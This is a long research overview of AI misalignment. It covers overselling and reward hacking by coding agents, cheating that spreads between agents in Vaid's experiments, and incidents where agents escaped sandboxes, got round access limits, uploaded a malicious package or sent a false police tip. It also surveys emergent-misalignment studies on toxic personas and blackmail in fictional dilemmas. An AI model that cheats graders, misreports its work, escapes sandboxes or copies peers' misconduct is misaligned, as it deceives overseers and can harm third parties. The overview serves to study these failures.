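Greenblatt worries most about AI safety research. Much of it has no automatic test, and even experts often disagree about its quality, so it is the kind of work on which he finds the models least reliable. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make agents good at programming, where they can measure success. The models could then speed up the development of more capable systems while producing bad safety research that looks good. He calls the extreme version of this "Slopolis".

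The argument depends on a large difference between the two kinds of research, and Greenblatt thinks the difference caused by apparent-success-seeking is only modest so far. Some safety research is also easy to check. For example, anyone can use statements already known to be false to test a method for detecting lies. People who distrust the models' work can still question them directly, and he finds that the models usually answer honestly. Instructions and reviews that he tailored to his own projects solved roughly 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another. He doubts this will be enough, since agents may come to produce work that satisfies any particular reviewer.

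A second route begins when people hand over all safety research to AI systems. Greenblatt expects this to become necessary, and to happen quickly, once AI systems are capable enough. The hope is that the first systems will be good enough to make their successors better, and so on. Suppose each generation's sloppiness is c times that of the generation before. If c is 0.8, the sloppiness halves in about three generations, and if c is 1.2, it doubles in about four. Nobody knows the real value, and a single factor is a very rough description. Serious harm by this route also requires developers to go ahead with the handover even though the sloppiness is visible. Greenblatt thinks it will be reasonably possible to notice, so he mainly fears that competition will give companies a strong incentive to overlook it and leave them no time to fix it.

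The remaining route leads to AI systems that take power. Most grading now covers one task at a time, but companies may increasingly train agents on real work, partly to cure the overselling, and judge them by much later results. An agent might then learn to care about whether anyone discovers a cheat, or whether it can tamper with the scoring. According to the essay's appendix, which Mallen mostly wrote, the danger is that if this motive became longer-term and broader, taking control would eventually be the most reliable way to succeed.

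This is the most speculative of the three. Habits such as ticking off unfinished items involve no planning ahead, and training on longer tasks might produce more habits instead of one far-sighted aim. The drift would have to turn a kludge into something much more like the single goal of the rival picture. Greenblatt adds that companies may keep whichever training methods produce models that behave well in use. This would favour models that cheat only in training, including schemers, but it would also favour models that have learned to confine a harmless trick to its original setting.

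### Forecasts and later models

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He also thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

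Later system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model, contain several large improvements. Digital Applied (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for a test in which a model had to summarise a coding session with failed tests and missing features. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often models used files or passwords outside a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks in the sandbox test could only be solved by escaping. The third comparison comes from peralice's own tests. Mythos and Fable models with the same number are one underlying model with different safeguards.

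| Behaviour | Comparison model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest summary of failed work | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Fable 5: 4.6% |
| Leaving the sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Cheating in tempting tasks | Opus 5.5: about 30% | Fable 5.2: about 10% |

Progress has been uneven. *Reward Hacking*, citing the model's system card, reports that Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April, still cheated on 20% of impossible coding tasks in the more favourable of two conditions. Greenblatt gives the same figure for tasks with a clear instruction not to cheat, and found it rather alarming. Digital Applied notes that Mythos 5 gave dishonest summaries somewhat more often than Fable 5, at 6%, and tended to present a real bug as a "design decision". This closely resembles the "additive approach" of Opus 4.5.

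The subtler habits seem to have changed least. peralice found that Fable 5.2 lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5, although it cheated less in obvious ways. In some cases it described its solution with slightly different numbers from those in its code, which made the solution sound legitimate. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. Anthropic's own testers concluded from an open-ended research exercise in biology that Mythos 5.2 "exhibits subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a small variation on existing work is (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). These errors could come from a lack of ability, but they make the work look better than it is, and a user who relied on it would be misled either way.

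It is also unclear how far the better scores carry over to ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, these tools linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a real choice it made. Anthropic did not estimate the direction or size of this effect on behaviour. peralice's 34% and 7% show that the effect can be large for at least one task.

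Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a related problem. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Anthropic wrote that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

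These agents were overstepping limits to complete a task, which Greenblatt had seen much less often than overselling. Since the report is a list of past cases, some from older models, it can't show whether the rate is rising or falling. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than some it had disclosed earlier. In September Anthropic described how Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software is installed from. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Because of such incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

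With four months left, the evidence is moving toward Greenblatt's 70% forecast for easily measured habits, but it gives little support to his 45% forecast. His forecasts also concern tasks that are as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old models, so a fixed test that newer models find easier cannot settle them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Greenblatt's agents mostly misled people and reviewers, but agents can also affect how other agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Vaid found that a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat almost every time after it sees another agent get away with it. He ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing their designs and predictions in advance. They involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

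Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. The test's expected answer was wrong, so any correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, while a cheating agent might write code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

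Working alone, agents cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work.

The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The cheats in those files came from real teammates, so they would have appeared more often on problems where cheating was tempting anyway. In a later experiment, Vaid set how many accepted cheats each agent saw, which gives a fairer comparison.

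| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is higher than the 7% for agents working alone, apparently because of a single sentence in the team instructions. It told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and they behaved as though this gave them permission to cheat, although it didn't. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions and left the file empty, 4 of 68 team agents cheated.

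### Why this is interaction

If each agent in a team of 16 cheated 7% of the time, as it does alone, the team would produce about one cheat per round, however many rounds it worked. Now suppose that every agent reads the file and that 94% of those who see an accepted cheat go on to cheat. The chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round is about 69% (1 − 0.93¹⁶), and if one does, about 15 of the 16 will cheat in the next round. In a team of four, the chance of a first-round cheat is only about 25%, so larger teams are at more risk even if their agents are the same.

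This jump happens because agents are occasionally willing to cheat and also readily treat a teammate's accepted work as a guide. Neither tendency would produce it alone. Following accepted work is useful in an honest team and is much of the reason for sharing work at all, but it also lets a cheat spread beyond the agent that wrote it. A developer who tested agents one at a time would miss this spread and measure only the 7%.

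Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents might take an accepted cheat as permission, or they might learn a method from it when their correct programs keep failing. Both seem to contribute. When he changed only one added line, to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. That supports the permission explanation, but 68% is still very high when the agents had just learned that the cheat was not allowed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Catching a cheat therefore does little to prevent further cheating if other agents can still read it.

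Warnings worked better, but only if they came early. When the file didn't label a cheat as accepted, one message from an honest agent in the team's chat cut cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after such a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the file showed it as accepted. When cheats were unlabelled, a second warning reduced cheating further. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated after no warning, 12 after one and 2 after two.

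### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid tested how far a single cheat could spread in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the work had no label showing whether the system had accepted it. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

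Copying may not explain all of that difference. Agents with cheating neighbours may more often have been in networks or rounds where cheating was common for another reason, such as seeing honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, seeing such failures raised cheating from 0% to 14%, even though the agents saw no one cheat. Cheating also spread less completely than in the small teams, perhaps because nothing in the networks marked a cheat as accepted.

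The cheating also didn't last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Elsewhere in the study, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem (70% versus 32%), but only if they continued in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The cheating that spread in these experiments was mostly a response to what the agents had just read. Training on reward hacking can have more lasting and general effects, but these experiments involved no training.

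The headline figures, including the 94% and the network results, also come from one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which accounts for about 80% of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but he cites a study in which an earlier one, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. It is still unknown how often a first cheat would arise in real use, and whether other kinds of misconduct spread in the same way.

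### Copying outside the experiments

In a larger research setting, Google DeepMind saw a similar spread among agents solving mathematical problems. According to tbreak, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, and the method entered the group's shared library. The group then "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

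AI agents have also shown signs of copying each other's misbehavior in real incidents. Redwood Research has published the written reasoning of OpenAI agents involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended task, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Redwood suggests that training agents to work under other agents may have taught them to go along with their peers' requests and copy their behavior, even when those peers are misbehaving.

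Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about how strong this influence was. The agents shared their methods on a message board that they would probably not have found unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Those who read it may have been unusually easy to persuade, and some might have cheated without any encouragement. In Vaid's experiments, the cheat was in a file that everyone on the team could open, so the agents did not have to look for it.

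## Emergent misalignment, where many bad behaviours trace to one cause

Some models learn one narrow bad habit and then misbehave on unrelated questions, which is the strongest evidence against the view that misalignment is the sum of many small biases. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, describes a "dial"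 inside the models that controls how evil they are.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) describes a control in which models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the users in the training data had explicitly asked for it. The answers contained the same code, so the difference must come from what an answer implies about whoever gives it. Someone who hides a flaw in your program is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes a flawed program because you asked for one is just being helpful.

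OpenAI researchers soon found the same effect without any code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and no set of correct answers did. When a user asked a model trained only on bad car maintenance advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

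How often the effect appears depends on the model and the data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and bad recommendations about extreme sports. On 168 questions about other subjects, the copies gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively. Insecure code seems to have less effect on open models than it had on GPT-4o. When Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on it and asked them eight of the original test questions, the average rate of misaligned answers rounded to zero.

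### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. They gave the model 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most. They then added each of these to the original GPT-4o's activity while it answered. Ten directions caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.

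The researchers call the most powerful of the ten directions the "toxic persona". In ordinary documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on prompts that ask a model to play a role in order to get around its safety training. Adding this direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity also perfectly distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

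Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Adding a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering with single features brought misaligned models nearly back to their original rates of misaligned answers. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

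These results suggest why training on a narrow task can cause broad misalignment. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. If developers then train it on bad car advice, strengthening a character who would give such advice is an easy way to fit the examples, and that character would also suggest robbing a bank or counterfeiting money. Wang and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they trained o3-mini with reinforcement learning. A grader rewarded wrong answers, and the model received only a score, with no examples of a villain's writing to imitate. It still became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

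The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After training on 120 examples of secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Training it instead on 120 correct answers about health, a subject unrelated to the original fault, reduced the rate to 0.5%. These results are consistent with many behaviours having a single cause. On a broader set of tests, however, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal even after about five times as much training.

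The ten directions also had different effects. The toxic persona direction produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a direction for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code tended to express a desire for control or violate privacy, and those trained on bad advice tended to give harmful advice. No single direction reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour. The "dial" is therefore better described as a group of related dials that narrow training tends to turn up together.

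### Do different bad lessons change the same parts?

If emergent misalignment has one cause, models that learn different bad lessons should change in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models, which they could use to suppress misalignment across models. Haseeb and Tahir then asked whether such models also rely on the same components.

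For each of their three fine-tuned models, the researchers defined a direction as the difference in average activity between 50 misaligned and 50 aligned answers to the same questions. They then tested 368 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones, by copying each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and measuring how far this moved the activity along the direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three models. If the rankings had been random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three top fives would have been about 1 in 1,000. But some overlap was likely anyway, because the three models came from the same original and the researchers found all three directions using the same answers, all written by the medical model.

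The researchers next replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model, then asked each altered model nine questions, 16 times each. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
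| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads matter, since random ones made little difference. But about a quarter of the misaligned answers remained in the finance and sports models, and well over half in the medical one. Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. On average, the transplants restored between 59% and 119% of those heads' original effect on how strongly the model preferred misaligned answers. The heads therefore have roughly the same effect in each model, but they don't account for all of the misalignment.

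Other methods give similar results. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified the parameters associated with one harmful subject and removed them before fine-tuning. This often reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on a different subject. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then steered the model towards honesty, using a direction from the original model. Its score on an honesty test rose well above the original's, but 21% to 24% of its answers were still misaligned. Apparently, dishonesty was part of the misalignment and could be corrected separately.

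### Character as the unit of misalignment

The persona selection model generalises the character-based explanation. According to Marks and colleagues, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would respond to the prompt that way. Training on the example should then make the Assistant more like that character.

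A strict version of this idea treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the Assistant is malicious rather than careful. A careful assistant slips a security flaw into a program 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the probability rises from 0.1% to about 5% after one example, 71% after two and 99% after three. If users ask for insecure code, both characters provide it equally often, so the probability stays at 0.1%, which matches the control result.

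The same reasoning suggests why the misbehaviour is patchy. A careless but kind assistant also writes flawed code. If it did so as often as a malicious one, no number of examples would distinguish the two, and the model would end up with a mixture of both. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence. Real fine-tuning also takes far more than three examples.

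Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, argue that misalignment is a change of character rather than an accumulation of errors. They fine-tuned two open models on questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Some training answers were just wrong, while others came from a model instructed to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. Training on the evil answers caused much more misalignment than training on the wrong ones, which caused almost none. The wrong answers lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test but the evil ones didn't, so lost ability can't explain the misalignment. Models that learned any of the three characters in one subject also showed it in others.

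This is good evidence that a character can spread more easily than a set of mistakes, but weaker evidence about where misalignment usually comes from, because Su and colleagues put a character into every training answer. They also found that wrong answers had almost no effect, which differs from OpenAI's result with GPT-4o even though they used OpenAI's data. They do not claim that character is the only hidden factor behind misalignment.

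Marks and colleagues are likewise unsure how much of a model's behaviour its character explains. They describe Claude Haiku 4.5 denying and then confirming that 3 + 5 = 8, apparently because of a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. They suspect that the model was trying and failing to portray a consistent Assistant, but the bias is little evidence of anyone's character. They also consider a case closer to misalignment as a sum of small biases, in which developers train a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch to whichever character holds a particular user's attention. The whole system would then promote engagement, although no character in it had that aim.

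### Harmless facts that imply a harmful person

In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues showed that a model can learn a bad character from training data in which every item is harmless. They fine-tuned a model on facts about a person, and no single fact was enough to identify that person. Together the facts implied one harmful figure, and the model took on that persona, including traits the training data never mentioned.

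This is less surprising once the probabilities are multiplied. If ten independent facts are each true of one person in ten, all ten together are true of about one person in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. A reviewer who checked the training examples one at a time would have no reason to remove any of them. A model can take on a harmless character in the same way. Marks and colleagues mention one that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

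This experiment fits both pictures, because small influences in the training data interact and add up during training to produce a single persona. Once the model has taken on that persona, its misbehaviour has a common source, and correcting its answers one by one would miss it.

### Learning to cheat at real tasks

Bad advice and biographical puzzles are artificial, but reward hacking happens in ordinary training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it can lead to much wider misalignment. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the team gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. After learning to cheat, the model also became deceptive and sabotaged work. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production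 RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute later found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's training environments.

Forbidding the cheating more strictly made the wider misbehaviour worse. The persona selection model's explanation is that an assistant that cheats after being told not to is defying its instructions, so rewarding it strengthens a defiant character. If the instructions allow the cheat, the assistant is only doing what it was asked. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for real bullying and praising a child for playing a bully on stage, where the child learns acting rather than bullying.

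Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a narrower effect when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model gave no misaligned answers to their 44 questions, but in other tests it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona direction was also more active after training, so measuring it showed a change that the main behavioural test did not show.

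*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, reports the most severe behaviour and also the clearest limits to it. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated tests of hacking ability, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. The same model without this training never attacked anything without permission. But the trained model appeared aligned wherever there was no clear grader, or no way to score well by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek rewards beyond the current task.

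One kind of training produced several serious behaviours, and the model's written reasoning suggests that it did them all to satisfy the grader. This supports the single-cause explanation, but the cause looks more like the fitness-seeker of Mallen's behavioral selection model than a generally evil character. One of the researchers warned that it is very hard to tell from normal alignment tests that anything is wrong with the model.

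### The same score, different misbehaviour

A single score for misalignment can make different problems look like one. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 models. They then used 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They reported the increase in each behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible. For example, if a model deceived 40% of the time before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards, its score would be 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

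They compared these profiles with the usual measure, the share of misaligned answers to eight of the original questions. That measure accounted for about 60% of the variation in the profiles, which suggests that much of the change is shared. But among pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% still differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

The overall rate accounted for 79% of the variation in hostility to humans, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. Gemma 3 4B became considerably more misaligned on average, with a score of 0.22, but its sycophancy hardly changed (0.005). In the newer Gemma 4 31B, deception rose by 0.43, while none of the other seven behaviours rose by more than 0.07. The deception scores need some caution because the models already deceived in roughly half to two thirds of cases before fine-tuning, so a modest increase takes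 up much of the remaining room. Each combination also had only one training run.

The misbehaviour also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on questions before fine-tuning to partly predict which ones it would answer badly afterwards. The narrow training may push the model towards bad behaviour in general, while what the model was like beforehand determines where the effect is strongest.

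The figure for sycophancy is the most interesting one for the idea that misalignment can be the sum of many small biases. The openly malicious behaviours rise and fall together fairly closely, but sycophancy, which is much more like the mild biases in the bed company's assistant, is less closely tied to them.

### Flattery and agreement come apart

Sycophancy itself may be several tendencies. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied how models respond to users' claims, such as "18 − 12 = 5". A model might agree with a false claim even though it can answer correctly (sycophantic agreement), or it might call the user brilliant (sycophantic praise). They compared both with genuine agreement, where the user's claim is correct. They used only questions that the model answered correctly without a suggested answer, so ignorance couldn't explain its agreement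 with false claims.

Each behaviour's direction was derived from differences in the model's average activity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of 0.99, but by layer 25 it had fallen to 0.07. The early layers seem to represent only that the model is agreeing, while later layers also represent whether the claim is true. The direction for praise stayed below 0.2 similarity with both kinds of agreement in every layer.

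Two behaviours could have different directions and still depend on each other, so the researchers also tested whether strengthening or weakening one direction changed the other behaviours. Strengthening sycophantic agreement left praise and genuine agreement almost unchanged, and changing either of the other two directions was similarly selective. If one mechanism produced all three behaviours, changing one direction should have changed all of them. Two smaller models showed the same pattern, though with some effects on the other behaviours.

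This is the clearest evidence against a single internal cause for mild misbehaviour. If a developer stops a model from endorsing false claims, it may still flatter users as much as before. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) adds that two models with the same sycophancy score may need different remedies, if one seeks approval and the other avoids conflict. But the main experiments used simple sums and facts, with praise that the researchers had added to the answers. And separate mechanisms in the finished model could still have the same origin in training, because raters who like being agreed with probably also like compliments.

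### Training on answers and training on reasons

Attempts to correct misalignment also provide evidence, because a fix for one fault that also removes others suggests that the faults are connected. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model could reach its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. According to Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases.

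The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas similar to the test, with answers in which the assistant behaved well. They then used answers that also explained the ethical reasons. Finally, they tried a different kind of conversation, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The amount of data is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

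| Training data | Amount | Misaligned behaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The advice data improved the test results as much with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in the broader assessment. This result depended on the quality of the explanations. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why), the misbehaviour rate went back up to 19%.

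Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training covered too few situations in which a model acts on its own, so in an unfamiliar dilemma the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems in stories tend to. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

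These results support both pictures. The good behaviour Claude learned from near-copies of the test stayed narrow, as it would if each misbehaviour needed its own correction. But the effects of training on explanations and stories carried over to situations they did not mention, so at least some of the misbehaviour must have had something in common. The researchers do not expect these methods to prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it, because the rewards there reinforce the wrong behaviour. They also did not test whether better ethical reasoning reduces small tendencies such as flattery or overselling.

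### What one intervention can show

Behaviours probably share a cause if one intervention changes them together, but probably not if each needs its own intervention. By this test, the malicious answers of emergently misaligned models largely share a cause, while sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise have separate causes.

The test can go wrong in both directions. An intervention may change many behaviours simply because it is broad. A month-long staff course may lead to better bookkeeping and politer emails, even if bad bookkeeping and rude emails had different causes. Training on a wide range of ethical advice could work the same way. Subtracting one direction or replacing five heads is more specific, so it gives more convincing evidence, especially when researchers compare it with an equally large random change, as Haseeb and Tahir did.

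A narrow fix can also fail to spread to behaviours that share a cause if it changes one behaviour without changing the cause. Suppose a wish to please makes an assistant both flatter people and hide bad news. Training it never to say "brilliant" would reduce the flattery but not the wish to please, so the assistant would still hide bad news. The training on near-copies of Anthropic's test may have failed to spread for this reason. Vennemeyer and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because praise had its own direction even in the early layers, but they could not rule out a common source that their method does not detect.

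Interventions can also show how much of each behaviour a common cause explains. If removing the supposed cause reduces one behaviour by 90% and another by 10%, it explains little of the second. An overall rate would hide this difference, so researchers need to measure each behaviour separately before and after the intervention.

### Are deliberately misaligned models like ordinary ones?

Most of the evidence for a single cause comes from models that researchers deliberately misaligned with one intervention, so the bad behaviours that followed have a common cause in training. These experiments show that one cause can produce many bad behaviours, but not that the many small faults of an ordinary model have one cause.

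The training data in these experiments is also unusually uniform. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. When they fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned before the fine-tuning. They also point out that their task was relatively easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had a copy of the model from just before a brief round of training. Ordinary training is much longer and more varied, so its effects could be harder to trace to a few directions.

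Newer models may also be less susceptible. The two most recent models that Domingues and colleagues tested changed least, and one of them, Qwen3.8 27B, hardly changed, with an average score of 0.001. But the researchers suspect that their fine-tuning method, which adjusts only some parts of a model, had little effect on Qwen3.8 27B because of its unusual design.

There are still good reasons to take the experiments seriously. The toxic persona already existed in GPT-4o before fine-tuning, since adding it to the original model's activity was enough to cause misalignment. It also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, well before the model gave any misaligned answers. A small amount of bad data might therefore push an ordinary model slightly towards a bad character, making many of its behaviours slightly worse at once. Such a model would look the same as one with many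 small biases that happen to point the same way. The reward-hacking experiments are closer to ordinary practice, because they used real training environments.

Ordinary models have serious faults that are hard to explain by a single cause. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations with 14 leading models from six companies and found two broad kinds of failure. In some, the model followed a harmful request, and in others it acted on its own motives against what people wanted. Training for more obedience could reduce the second kind but make the first worse, because a model that follows harmful requests is already too obedient. Better ethical judgement might reduce both.

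## Measuring small tendencies across millions of conversations

A bias too weak to notice in any one answer can still show up as a difference between two rates. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model agrees with users' mistakes more often than the old one. Each does so with a probability near p, and the developer collects n answers from each. Even if the models are equally likely to do so, the two measured rates will differ by chance, typically by √(2p(1 − p)/n). This is the standard error, and the measured difference divided by it is the z-score.

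Testers usually report a difference only if the z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time by chance alone. For an 80% chance of reaching 1.96, the true difference d must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving d = 2.8√(2p(1 − p)/n) for n, the number of answers needed from each model, gives about 16p(1 − p)/d². *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared* (Lehr, 1992) offered the 16 as a crude rule that statisticians in drug research could remember, and Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives it from 1.96 and 0.84.

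| Rate near | Difference to detect | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 percentage points | 400 |
| 50% | 1 point | 40,000 |
| 50% | 0.1 point | 4 million |
| 0.1% | 0.1 point (a doubling) | 24,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 point (a rise of a tenth) | 1.7 million |

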